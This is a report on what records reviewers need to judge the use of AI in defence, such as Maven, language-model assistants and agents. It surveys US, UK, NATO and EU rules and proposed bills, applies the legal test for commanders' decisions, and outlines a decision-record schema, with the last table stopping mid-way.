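# Audit trails for AI used in defence: what reviewers need and how it is recorded during use

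## Operational audit trails and the people who review them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, recommend targets, draft plans and do office work. Eventually someone who was not present has to judge one of those uses, and that person depends on an audit trail, a time-ordered record from which an authorised person can reconstruct what a system and its users did. The term comes from accounting and computer security and is much older than modern AI. The *audit trail* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gathers the official American definitions. One covers only who has accessed a system and what they did. Another covers the whole sequence of activities around an event, from start to result. Reviewers of military AI need the second kind, because a list of log-ins explains very little about a decision.

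Suppose a supply officer asks a route-planning program at 05:40 how to get a fuel convoy to a forward base by 09:00. The program ranks the northern of two roads first, and the officer accepts. Engineers had closed a bridge on that road during the night, so the convoy has to turn back. The program's audit trail would show the request, the ranking and the acceptance, each with its time, but not whether the officer was careless.

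To judge that, a reviewer needs the operational context, meaning the circumstances that make a recorded action understandable: the mission, the authority behind it, the rules in force, the time available, the quality of the data and the condition of the system. Here the context includes the nine o'clock deadline, an order that kept convoys off the southern road, and a feed of engineers' reports that had stopped at midnight. A decision record brings this together for one decision by linking the entries from the data the system used through to the action people took. For the convoy, those entries are probably spread across four or five systems.

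*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes audit records from the logs that most software already keeps. Developers read logs to find faults, while an audit record serves someone who must reach a judgement, perhaps long afterwards and with only partial access to the system. In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) makes a related distinction between evidence that lets a reviewer replay a decision and evidence needed to evaluate it. Rerunning the route planner on the same data would produce the northern road again. That would show the program was consistent, but not whether anyone should have trusted it with reports nearly six hours old. Solozobov developed the idea for financial fraud detection and supports it with analysis, not field trials, but nothing in it depends on finance.

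### Kinds of use and the traces they leave

A decision-support system informs or recommends a decision that a human then takes. The best-known military example is the Maven Smart System, the US Defense Department's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, and its lead software contractor is the data company Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven puts surveillance feeds and other data onto a live map that its users share. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone video for possible targets and mark each one with a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts check these labels. A user can then pick a target, compare the available strike assets by time, distance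 and fuel, order the strike and watch its effects within the same program. Maven also has language-model tools for querying documents and building assistants.

Use of the Maven Smart System has spread quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in a region or field, already had it. By September it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps expanded its licences again on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) describes officials adding logistics, readiness and budget data. A decision made in Maven may therefore concern a strike or a shipment of spare parts,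 and the two need very different records.

A system of this kind records detections and clicks, such as a model drawing a box, an analyst confirming it and an officer choosing an aircraft. These records should be easier to connect now that the whole sequence is in one program. CSIS quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, recalling that staff moved detections by hand across eight or nine systems. The trail is weakest for the data coming into the program, because many different organisations may own the feeds and the shared picture keeps changing.

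The Pentagon offers commercial language-model assistants, which answer questions and draft text, through a portal called GenAI.mil. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reports that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel have used it, about half a million of them almost daily, and that officials plan to extend such models to secret and top-secret networks. The record of each use is a conversation, and repeating a question does not reliably produce the same answer. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft's Copilot which military materials it could usefully summarise. When they repeated the conversation on another day, Copilot added field exercises and after-action reviews to its list for no apparent reason. Copilot has changed since then, but a language model's wording still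 usually depends partly on chance, so reviewers need a saved copy of an answer to know reliably what it said.

The answers also contain more to check than they used to. Gregory Allen, an architect of US policy on military AI, described the change in Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). An image model of 2019 might identify twenty people in a photograph. A current model can also identify that none of them were there yesterday and that they are standing next to a vehicle with a particular range. Instead of checking a single label, a reviewer now has to trace each of several claims to its own source.

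An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling software tools. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports that Pentagon staff built more than 103,000 of them in under five weeks in spring 2026. By June the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, put the number at hundreds of thousands. Breaking Defense also reported 1.1 million sessions, where a session is one use of one agent by one user. That figure shows how much agents are used, but it doesn't record what they did, and within one session an agent may open files, query a database and send messages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to record each tool call with its inputs and results, along with the plans the agent rejected. It advises organisations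 that deploy agents to fit the logging to the operational context.

Agents raise two further difficulties. First, Solozobov points out that they break one decision into many, spread across systems that keep separate evidence, which makes it hard to assign responsibility. Second, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) assumes that an agent and the team running it write their own records and may leave things out. A reviewer therefore also needs entries from a system that neither controls, such as a mail gateway run by another team. This is relevant to the military because drafting after-action reports is among the most popular uses of Pentagon agents. Staff should review each draft before submitting it, but an AI system may now write the first version of a document that later reviewers treat as evidence.

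An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, a retired US general gives the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. The audit trail for such a weapon contains no operator input at the moment of attack. People choose the weapon, the place, the duration and the permitted targets beforehand, and the rest of the trail consists of sensor data and the weapon's internal events. If the weapon destroys itself on impact, any data it has not transmitted is lost.

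### Who reviews the records

An authorised reviewer is a person, inside or outside the chain of command, with the clearance and legal authority to examine the records. Different reviewers ask different questions about the same decision.

| Reviewer | Main question | Evidence they need most |
|---|---|---|
| Commander, after an operation | Did the system help the unit do its job, and what should change? | The plan set against events, including delays and overrides |
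| Legal adviser | Was the decision lawful on the information reasonably available at the time? | What people knew, what they could have found out, the rules of engagement (orders on when and how to use force) |
| Criminal or administrative investigator | Who did what, knowing what, and did anyone break a law or an order? | Named users, exact times, unaltered originals |
| Inspector general (an internal watchdog with some independence from commanders) | Is this a single lapse or a pattern? | Many records over months, with approvals and training files |
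| Civilian-harm assessor | Did this operation hurt civilians, and what did the force believe about their presence? | Place, time, weapon, imagery from before and after |
| Legislator | What does the force use AI for, and who makes the final decision? | Policies, totals, sample cases |
| Ally | Did our data or our people contribute, and within the limits we set? | The origin of shared data and the terms of its release |
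| Supplier | Did our product fail, and in which version? | Configuration, error reports, the inputs that led to the fault |

*The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) works through a fictional case from a British government training card. A commander orders an urgent strike on an AI system's recommendation, the system's picture of civilian movements turns out to be wrong, and the strike does excessive harm. The legal test is what the commander expected when deciding, whatever the outcome, and it takes into account information the commander could reasonably have obtained as well as information actually to hand. A legal adviser therefore needs more than a record of the AI system, which would omit the other sources available to the commander. The test also depends on operational context, so a headquarters choosing when to attack must verify a target more thoroughly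 than a patrol firing back in an ambush.

Legislators are further removed from individual decisions. Good Morning America reported that at a Senate hearing in April 2026, Senator Jacky Rosen asked the defense secretary to reconfirm what he planned to use AI for, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said she had yet to hear him rule out AI making final targeting decisions. Legislators cannot settle either matter from a single decision record. They need to know how many such records exist and whether the human approvals in them follow a consistent rule.

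A defence AI system rarely comes from one company. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) distinguishes the developers who build an AI system from the integrators who fit it into an organisation and make sure users understand what it displays. It argues that after a failure, people tend to blame faulty design or user error and overlook the integrators. The paper is about decisions to go to war, but Maven is structured the same way, with Palantir as the integrator and other firms supplying the language models. Those models can be replaced. In September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Someone reviewing a decision from the previous spring may therefore find that the same interface now uses a different model. To detect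 the change, they would need a record of the configuration when the decision was made, including the exact model version, instructions, settings, thresholds and connected tools.

### Evidence from before, during and after use

Some evidence, including test results, legal reviews, approvals and training records, exists before anyone uses the system. It helps reviewers judge whether people had good reason to rely on the system. Sari and Evans note that commanders may rely on testing done by others and need not test everything themselves. But this evidence describes the system at one point in time, so reviewers could not learn about the dead feed that morning from a test report on the route planner. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, observe that after a failure organisations often cannot establish which version was live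 or who approved it.

The audit trail provides evidence recorded while the system is in use. Reviewers also need interviews, site visits, medical reports and imagery gathered afterwards, because the system's records contain only what its sensors and users entered. For example, only a visit to a bridge can establish whether a fuel truck could have crossed it. Ojewale and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a bank investigating bad advice from its chatbot. With a full audit trail, the bank does not have to reconstruct basic facts about versions and approvals from memory, but it must still interview staff to learn why things went wrong.

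Memory is a poor substitute for records at the speed of current operations. Stanley stated in a sworn declaration, which Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, that US forces used AI to strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes. Many teams shared the work, but an officer who approved dozens of strikes in a shift will struggle to recall how one differed from the others.

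### What disappears unless someone records it

Data that changes is the first to be lost, because live databases often overwrite old values with new ones. If the engineers' feed comes back at 06:15, the planner's road table will show the bridge as closed from then on. An investigator who opens the table at noon will see the closure and may conclude that the officer ignored it. To prevent that mistake, the system must save the data as it stood at 05:40, or record every change with its time so that a reviewer can reconstruct the earlier data.

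A perfect copy of the data does not establish what the screen showed. Two users of the same map can have different layers, filters and zoom levels. A warning that the engineers' feed was stale may have been in the database, but the officer would have had to go through three menus to see it. Software updates later change the display, so nobody can call up the old view. To judge whether the officer had a fair chance to notice the problem, a reviewer needs a saved image of the screen or enough settings to rebuild it.

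What the officer looked at is the hardest thing to recover. A click on "accept" does not show whether the officer opened the bridge reports first or showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Solozobov concedes that trace data alone cannot distinguish a real human review from a ceremonial one. Records of which panels the officer opened, and for how long, narrow the possibilities. An interview also helps, but by then the officer knows the outcome, and that affects what they remember.

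### Limits of an audit trail

Keeping records is a duty in some settings, but a record does not make the decision in it lawful. If the commander in Sari and Evans' case relied on the system without understanding its reasons and passed over other available information, the strike broke the law, and a complete audit trail would document the breach. A commander who made an honest and reasonable mistake acted lawfully even if civilians died in large numbers, and the trail may be the best way to show it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) similarly argues that under the European Union's AI Act, logging can support human oversight but does not by itself meet the obligation to provide it.

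Recording does not make a system accurate either. If a vision model takes a bus for a missile launcher, the trail preserves the error, and somebody still has to notice it. Ojewale and colleagues add that a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. The convoy's record might show that the officer accepted the northern road eight seconds after the ranking appeared, without showing whether he chose it because of the ranking. Perhaps he had driven that road the day before and would have chosen it anyway.

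## Which rules require records of military AI use

The published rules on military AI in the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO mostly require documentation and monitoring. They do not require a record of each decision that AI helps people make. Documentation covers a system's design, data and tests, and who approved it. Monitoring tracks the system's performance once people use it, and can consist entirely of totals. The fuel convoy's unit could have extensive documentation of its route planner and a monthly figure for how often the planner's routes worked, but no record of what the planner displayed at 05:40.

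When records of individual decisions survive, it is usually because of older duties that cover all military work, such as investigating suspected war crimes, keeping public records and protecting computer networks. Three proposals in Congress would add to these duties.

### American policy

The Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. One is that AI should be traceable, which the department explained as staff understanding the technology, with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". An auditor could check all of this for the route planner without looking at any of its routes. The principle still applies. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes the department's "Responsible AI" programme as the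 means of putting the 2020 principles into practice.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, revised in January 2023, covers autonomous weapon systems and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Designers must use technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain, and they must give operators clear feedback on the system's status. Auditable weapons are easier to investigate, but these duties concern design, and a weapon that showed its operator every change of status but saved none of them could arguably still comply. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability, noted that the revision replaced "shall" with "will".

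Programs such as Maven, which advise people but don't fire weapons, are largely outside the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes closing this gap by changing the definition to count software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Targeting software would then have to meet the same auditability requirement as a missile. According to an article in Just Security, an online journal of national security law, the directive needs tighter definitions but no overhaul, because officials and commentators routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

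In January 2026 the department issued a new AI strategy, which GAO describes as an effort to put speed first. The strategy plans for faster adoption and adds no duty to record decisions. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It rescinded NSM-25, a Biden-era memorandum. Under the framework that accompanied NSM-25, agencies had to list their high-impact AI uses every year and monitor them.

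NSPM-11 contains no logging requirement either, although parts of it would be hard to carry out without records. It makes commanders accountable for keeping AI use within the law on privacy and civil liberties. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and take corrective action. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no supplier can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies enforce this and file the approvals, they will have a dated history of major model changes, which would help a reviewer establish which configuration was in use when a past decision was made.

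The memorandum left the more detailed rules for later. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. By the same date, the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for the government's most sensitive networks, were to issue a policy on governing AI in those networks. Just Security described the update to the directive as still pending in late July. Neither document appears to have been public by early December, though either could exist in restricted form, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex.

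Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm that advises government contractors, thinks the new directive could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. The governance policy is easier to predict, because it must include "implementation and reporting requirements" and, where appropriate, follow M-25-21, the budget office's rules for civilian agencies. Those rules require testing, impact assessments and continued monitoring of high-impact uses. A military version would probably restore some of the oversight that ended with NSM-25 without requiring a record of each decision.

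The Pentagon has been slow to carry out even its existing plans. A 2022 document divided its Responsible AI programme into 64 tasks. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports GAO's finding that 29 were incomplete in April 2026. The department had aimed to finish 76 percent of the tasks by the end of fiscal year 2025. It tracked how many were complete but had no measure of whether they made AI systems more trustworthy. The division responsible had filled three of its ten posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

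GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four respondents said no requirements for their project matched the Responsible AI tenets, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). Ten projects cannot represent the whole department, but the answers suggest that some teams lack even the monitoring that a later reviewer might fall back on.

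An inventory of projects does not fill the gap. GAO reports that the department counted 378 AI use cases in February 2026, far fewer than the agents Pentagon staff built that spring. The inventory can show legislators where the department uses AI, but investigators cannot use it to find out what a particular agent did on a given afternoon.

### British and NATO policy

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is the main British policy. It covers software that identifies objects in surveillance imagery, tools that suggest courses of action, and logistics planning, which would include a British route planner. It exempts ordinary office tools, including Microsoft's Copilot, when the material they produce is low-risk. Someone has to judge that risk beforehand, without knowing every later use of the material, and a summary written for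 a routine meeting may later be included in a targeting file.

JSP 936 goes further than the American documents in several respects. Staff must state on any document or image they produce with AI that they used AI. Where the risk is high, whoever owns the risk of a decision based on that product should have access to information on how the AI was developed, used and assured. When AI advises an operator, the project team should identify alternative sources of information and their provenance, meaning the recorded origin of the data and everything done to it since, to show how much the AI may influence the operator. For the convoy, a team following this guidance would have noted that the officer could also telephone the engineers, and that the planner's road data came from the engineers' reports.

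These duties still mostly concern the system or its products. The policy requires data provenance, monitoring in use and assurance evidence that others can audit, but it does not specify a log of each decision. It leaves general documentation to existing software policy. When a component carries major risk, it calls for a recorded reason for choosing AI over older technology. Much of the wording is "should" instead of "must", and projects that cannot meet a requirement may tailor it if they manage the added risk. British publications in this series normally put binding direction in Part 1 and guidance in Part 2, so a recommendation in Part 2 to log decisions would be advice that a project could decline.

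In 2021, NATO's members adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI. Under one, on explainability and traceability, people should be able to understand and review AI applications through suitable methods, sources and procedures. Another requires clear human responsibility. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares this language with the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the British "appropriate human oversight". All three phrases concern who should be in charge, but none specifies what evidence of that judgement or oversight should remain, so a force could satisfy any of them and still have nothing to show an outsider afterwards.

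### Duties that apply to any military decision

States have to investigate suspected war crimes whether or not AI was involved. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require them to search for people suspected of grave breaches, the most serious war crimes, and to try them or hand them over to another state that will. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers that customary law, which binds all states, includes a broader duty to investigate war crimes by a state's own forces. The Defense Department's law-of-war policy also requires personnel to report possible violations when there is credible information about them.

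The duty to investigate is the strongest legal reason to keep decision records, but an indirect one. It begins when an allegation surfaces, which can be weeks after a strike, and by then the live map has changed many times. Investigators must use whatever evidence survives. No treaty obliges a force to save what the commander's screen showed in case of a later complaint. The lack of a record can also hurt a commander who acted lawfully.

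The US Federal Records Act covers information in any form that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business and that is worth preserving, for example as evidence of the agency's decisions. A National Guard memo of August 2025 applied records law to AI prompts and outputs. Under that approach, a planner's exchange with a chatbot can be a federal record, just as a letter can.

The National Archives lets agencies destroy many intermediate records, such as drafts, once they have produced the final version and no longer need the earlier material for their business. Suppose a staff officer asks a language model for three possible plans, edits one and signs it. The signed plan stays on file, but the agency may lawfully destroy the request and the two rejected plans. A reviewer would want those records to see whether the model's suggestions led the officer towards a bad choice.

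### What security logs record

The most detailed recording duties come from computer security. NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, has a family of controls for audit records. An organisation first decides which types of event to log. Each entry must establish what type of event occurred, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the people or programs involved. Other controls cover accurate time stamps, protection against tampering, retention, and the response when logging fails.

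The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets security requirements for US national security systems, including military networks, that equal or exceed those for other federal systems. Security Buzz's *NSPM-12 Rewires the Governance of America's Most Sensitive Cyber Networks* adds that the Committee on National Security Systems can now issue standards aligned with NIST's and binding directives to everyone who operates such systems. The committee could in principle order AI decision logging on all these systems.

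In the convoy case, a compliant security log might show that the officer signed in at 05:31 from a particular terminal, that the route planner read the road table at 05:40, and that the officer's account saved an order shortly afterwards. Each entry would probably be marked "success", which in a security log means that the computer completed the operation. The road table was nearly six hours out of date, but the log would look the same if it had been current.

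Such a log contains little about the decision itself. It need not include the two routes, their ranking, the contents of the road table, the nine o'clock deadline or the order that closed the southern road to convoys. For a language model, it may record that an account sent a request and received a reply, but not the text of either. Security staff built these logs to find intruders and misuse by insiders, for which the identity of the account and the time of access matter most. A reviewer can still use the logs to confirm who was present and expose a false entry elsewhere in the audit trail.

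NIST's catalogue includes controls that come closer to a decision record. One requires evidence strong enough that a person cannot later deny an action, such as approving a document. Another, called session audit, lets an organisation capture the content of a user's session, possibly including the screen. None of NIST's three standard baselines includes session audit, so an organisation has to choose it unless the rules for national security systems add it. A designer may therefore be able to get part of a decision record from a security tool the force already owns.

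### The civilian comparison

The European Union's AI Act is an example of a law that directly requires logging. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and check how it is operating. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the systems. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them.

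For most systems, Article 12 does not specify which events to log. It is much more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Their logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. These logs come close to a decision record because they link the data to the output and the output to the people who verified it, but they need not include the reasons for what the users did next.

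The Act excludes systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its logging duty would therefore cover a police force that matches a face to a watchlist, but not an army that matches a vehicle to a target list. The exclusion depends on the purpose of the use, so the Act still applies to the civilian use of a product that serves both soldiers and border police. A supplier that sells to both markets may already need to build much of the logging that a military buyer would want, and the buyer could ask for it in the contract.

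### Proposals in Congress

Two Senate bills would create explicit recording duties. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require a senior official to confirm in writing that the department had completed a list of preparations before a "high-consequence" AI application went into operational use. Under section 3(c)(6), the list includes "logging, auditability, and record-retention mechanisms" that are "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review". An after-action review is a structured examination of what people planned for an operation, what happened and why.

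The bill covers target recommendation and the fusion of intelligence for lethal operations, so it would apply to decision-support systems like Maven as well as weapons. It does not list required entries or set a retention period, and its phrase "as appropriate to the application" would let the approving official accept a log with little detail. The test is still practical because it ties the mechanisms to three uses that a reviewer can try out. For example, an official could ask an investigator to work through a trial case and see whether the records were enough.

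Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, the HALO Act, is more specific about what records must contain. Section 3(b)(2)(C) would require each covered system to create and maintain "records of target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions". These would have to be "sufficiently detailed to enable post-engagement review of compliance". Other provisions would separately require auditable technology and continuous monitoring, so neither appears to be intended as a substitute for records.

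The term "decision logic" will be hard to apply to neural networks. In an older system that follows written rules, engineers can save the rule that produced a decision. A neural network computes its choice using millions or billions of numerical weights, and a lawyer cannot tell from a copy of those weights why the network selected one vehicle over another. A workable interpretation would be that the record must include the inputs, the scores, the alternatives and the configuration.

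The records must include the actions of the designated commander, whom the HALO Act defines as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. The Act lets one commander answer for a whole class of engagements, so the records might show a general approving a category of targets in the morning but nothing the general did about a particular strike that afternoon. The operator's entries would have to supply the rest. The bill also covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so it is debatable whether it applies to planning software that advises a human staff.

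The third proposal comes from the House Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". This includes operational planning, target development and matching weapons to targets. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a big change. The effect on record-keeping would depend on how the Pentagon worded the extension. If it kept the current auditability wording, planning software would need auditable data sources but no log of each plan.

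None of the three appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Senate referred the HALO Act to its Armed Services Committee on 8 June, with no sign of progress since. Both Senate bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first.

Applied to the fuel convoy, the various rules would produce very different evidence.

| Rule | Would it cover the route planner? | What a reviewer could expect |
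|---|---|---|
| US ethical principles of 2020 | Yes | Design documents and a description of the data sources |
| Directive 3000.09 | No, because the planner is not a weapon | Nothing |
| JSP 936 | Yes, in a British unit | A label stating that AI helped make the plan, provenance of the road data, assurance evidence |
| US Federal Records Act | Yes | The final movement order, perhaps also the request and the ranking |
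| NIST audit controls | Yes | The officer's account, the times and the files that the program opened |
| EU AI Act | No, because of the military exclusion | Nothing |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (proposed) | Only if the defense secretary adds this kind of logistics to the list | Logs good enough for an investigation |
| HALO Act (proposed) | No, because the planner is not a weapon | Nothing |

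### Would such duties slow adoption?

The current administration thinks oversight has already delayed the armed forces. In NSPM-11, President Trump wrote that previous administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" while competitors kept building. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the memorandum as a decisive shift in priority from governance to speed. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, objects that the text gives only token attention to constitutional rights and privacy.

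The concern about delay is reasonable. Each new record-keeping duty requires engineers, storage and people with clearances, and a force that waits for a perfect logging system may go without a tool that could have saved lives. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI for mission and target planning "begs for legislative oversight". He also warned that needless controls would mean missed opportunities, and that it would be hard to loosen restrictions in time as the technology improves.

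Approval and recording cause different delays, though the debate often treats them as one burden. Gillibrand's bill would require sign-off by an official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It would also normally require notice to Congress 15 days before a new category of application went into use, or up to 48 hours after deployment in extraordinary circumstances. Those steps could delay a useful system. Engineers have to build automatic logging into the system, but the officer choosing a road at 05:40 does not have to wait for it. A force worried about speed could cut approval steps and still record decisions.

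GAO replies more generally that responsible development lets troops adopt AI quickly and with confidence. This argument is plausible but largely untested, because the Responsible AI programme has unfinished plans and vacant posts. Clark's account of targeting suggests a more concrete reason to keep records. Conventional planning involves many specialists, whose disagreements act as checks on one another, while the reasoning of an AI system is almost impossible to follow. Those specialists also produce emails, drafts and minutes as they work. When one program takes over much of the job, fewer of these records exist, so a force that wants to know later why it chose a target has to create other records deliberately.

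## What a reviewer needs to know about one decision

Designers can work out what belongs in a decision record by listing the questions a reviewer will have to answer and the evidence needed to answer each one. For an attack, most of these questions come from the law of armed conflict.

### The reasonable commander

The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. In *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia noted that the rule does not refer to the damage an attack actually causes. The judges asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers call this the reasonable-commander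 test. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes the standard as what a trained and competent commander would decide under similar conditions.

The judges in the Galić case considered one shelling disproportionate even though half the victims were soldiers, because the attackers could clearly have expected excessive civilian harm when they planned it.

Investigators usually know more than the commander did. Suppose a force strikes a building at 03:00, and an informant reports at 04:00 that a family was sleeping there. By noon the report is in the same intelligence file as everything the commander had before the strike. The tribunal cited a German declaration that courts should judge such decisions on the information available at the time, not on hindsight. A reviewer can do that only if the record shows, for each item, when someone observed the fact and when the report reached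 the people deciding. For the convoy's closed bridge, the record would show that the report reached them at 06:15, after the officer had chosen the route.

Lawyers disagree about how much information counts as available. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes the US Law of War Manual, which lets commanders attack despite some doubt if they decide in good faith on the information available to them at the time and take feasible precautions to verify the target. Another Lieber Institute commentary argues that international law goes further and requires commanders to consider all relevant information that is reasonably available. Australia's 1991 declaration on Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, reproduced in WIPO's legal database, refers to "information from all sources".

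On the narrower view, a copy of the commander's screen and reports might be enough. On the broader view, a reviewer also needs to know which other sources the commander could have consulted in time. Designers cannot predict which view a future court will take, so the record should support both.

A reviewer also needs to know who set the deadline for the decision and why. A commander may have ninety seconds because a vehicle is about to leave, or because headquarters wants fifty strikes a shift. Human Rights Watch's *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot use the shortage as an excuse.

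### Five groups of fields

A complete record covers the system's inputs and data access, its configuration, its outputs, the human decisions and the operational context.

The inputs are the data that the system received, with the source, version and two timestamps of each item. Data access also includes what the system and its users searched for, opened or failed to reach. A failed request for drone footage is worth keeping because it shows that someone tried to check. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) observes that integrated screens hide many layers of processing, which makes it hard for operators to question where data came from. If operators could not see this during the operation, they cannot supply it in an interview afterwards, so the software has to record it.

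The configuration shows whether the system that advised the commander was the one that engineers had tested and lawyers had reviewed. Thresholds are especially important because they determine what people never see. Solozobov gives the example of a payment that receives a risk score of 0.72 from a fraud model. The bank reviews only payments that score 0.75 or higher, so this one goes through. If it turns out to be fraudulent, investigators need the threshold as well as the score.

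Some armed forces have used a similar threshold for civilian deaths, the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, which Dorsey describes. A strike expected to kill fewer civilians than this number may go ahead without higher approval. If targeting software applies such a number, the record should contain it and the name of the person who set it. Otherwise a reviewer may be unable to tell why a strike was not sent to a senior officer for approval.

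Outputs include everything the system showed the user, including lower-ranked options, warnings and its stated uncertainty. Opinio Juris notes that automation bias is a particular risk when a system presents a result with high confidence. *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, the British training card behind Sari and Evans' case, suggests that the commander might have reconsidered if the system had emphasised the limits of its data on civilian movements. A reviewer applying the same reasoning to a real strike needs to know whether the system showed a warning.

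The record of a human decision needs to include each person's name and role, what they advised or decided, when and why, and any disagreement. Dorsey warns of anchoring, in which an initial figure pulls later judgements towards it. If software estimates two civilian deaths before the commander has considered the question, the commander may settle on a figure near two even when newer information suggests ten. A reviewer can look for this effect if the record shows when the software and the commander each made their estimate.

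Software is least likely to record the operational context by itself. This group includes:

- the mission, because a reviewer cannot weigh civilian harm without knowing what the attack was for. Australia's declaration counts the advantage from the attack as a whole, so the record must connect a strike to the wider operation.
- the commander's authority and the rules of engagement, which establish whether this person could order this attack
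- the time available and the reason for the limit
- the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and their property
- known gaps in the data, which affect how much trust the forecast deserved
- whether the system was inside its approved conditions of use

The record of a decision should include the system's approved conditions of use, because uses change. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) point out in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that Maven began as a video analysis tool and that its operators later used it for targeting. A legal review of the original use might not cover the new one. Ojewale and colleagues cite earlier work that treats approvals, waived risks and limits on use as evidence in their own right. A decision record can link to these documents without copying them.

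### The Decision Event Schema

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) offers a detailed format for much of this evidence. Its Decision Event Schema is a list of named fields for one decision, with rules that software can check. Solozobov surveyed more than 25 existing formats and found none that combined a model's output, the rules applied to it, the connections between systems and the human oversight. Each of the schema's six groups of fields corresponds to a property the evidence should have and a way the evidence tends to decay.

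| Property | What the fields hold | How the evidence decays |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic completeness | The trigger for the decision, the inputs and their sources, the active configuration | The logged context stops matching the real inputs |
| Causal reconstructability | The rules or model, the output, any alternatives | The description of the logic falls behind the live system |
| Cross-system coupling | Other systems that fed into the decision or use its result | Coverage shrinks as more systems connect |
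| Evidence of decision quality | Confidence, calibration dates, missing or old data | Quality measures lapse under pressure |
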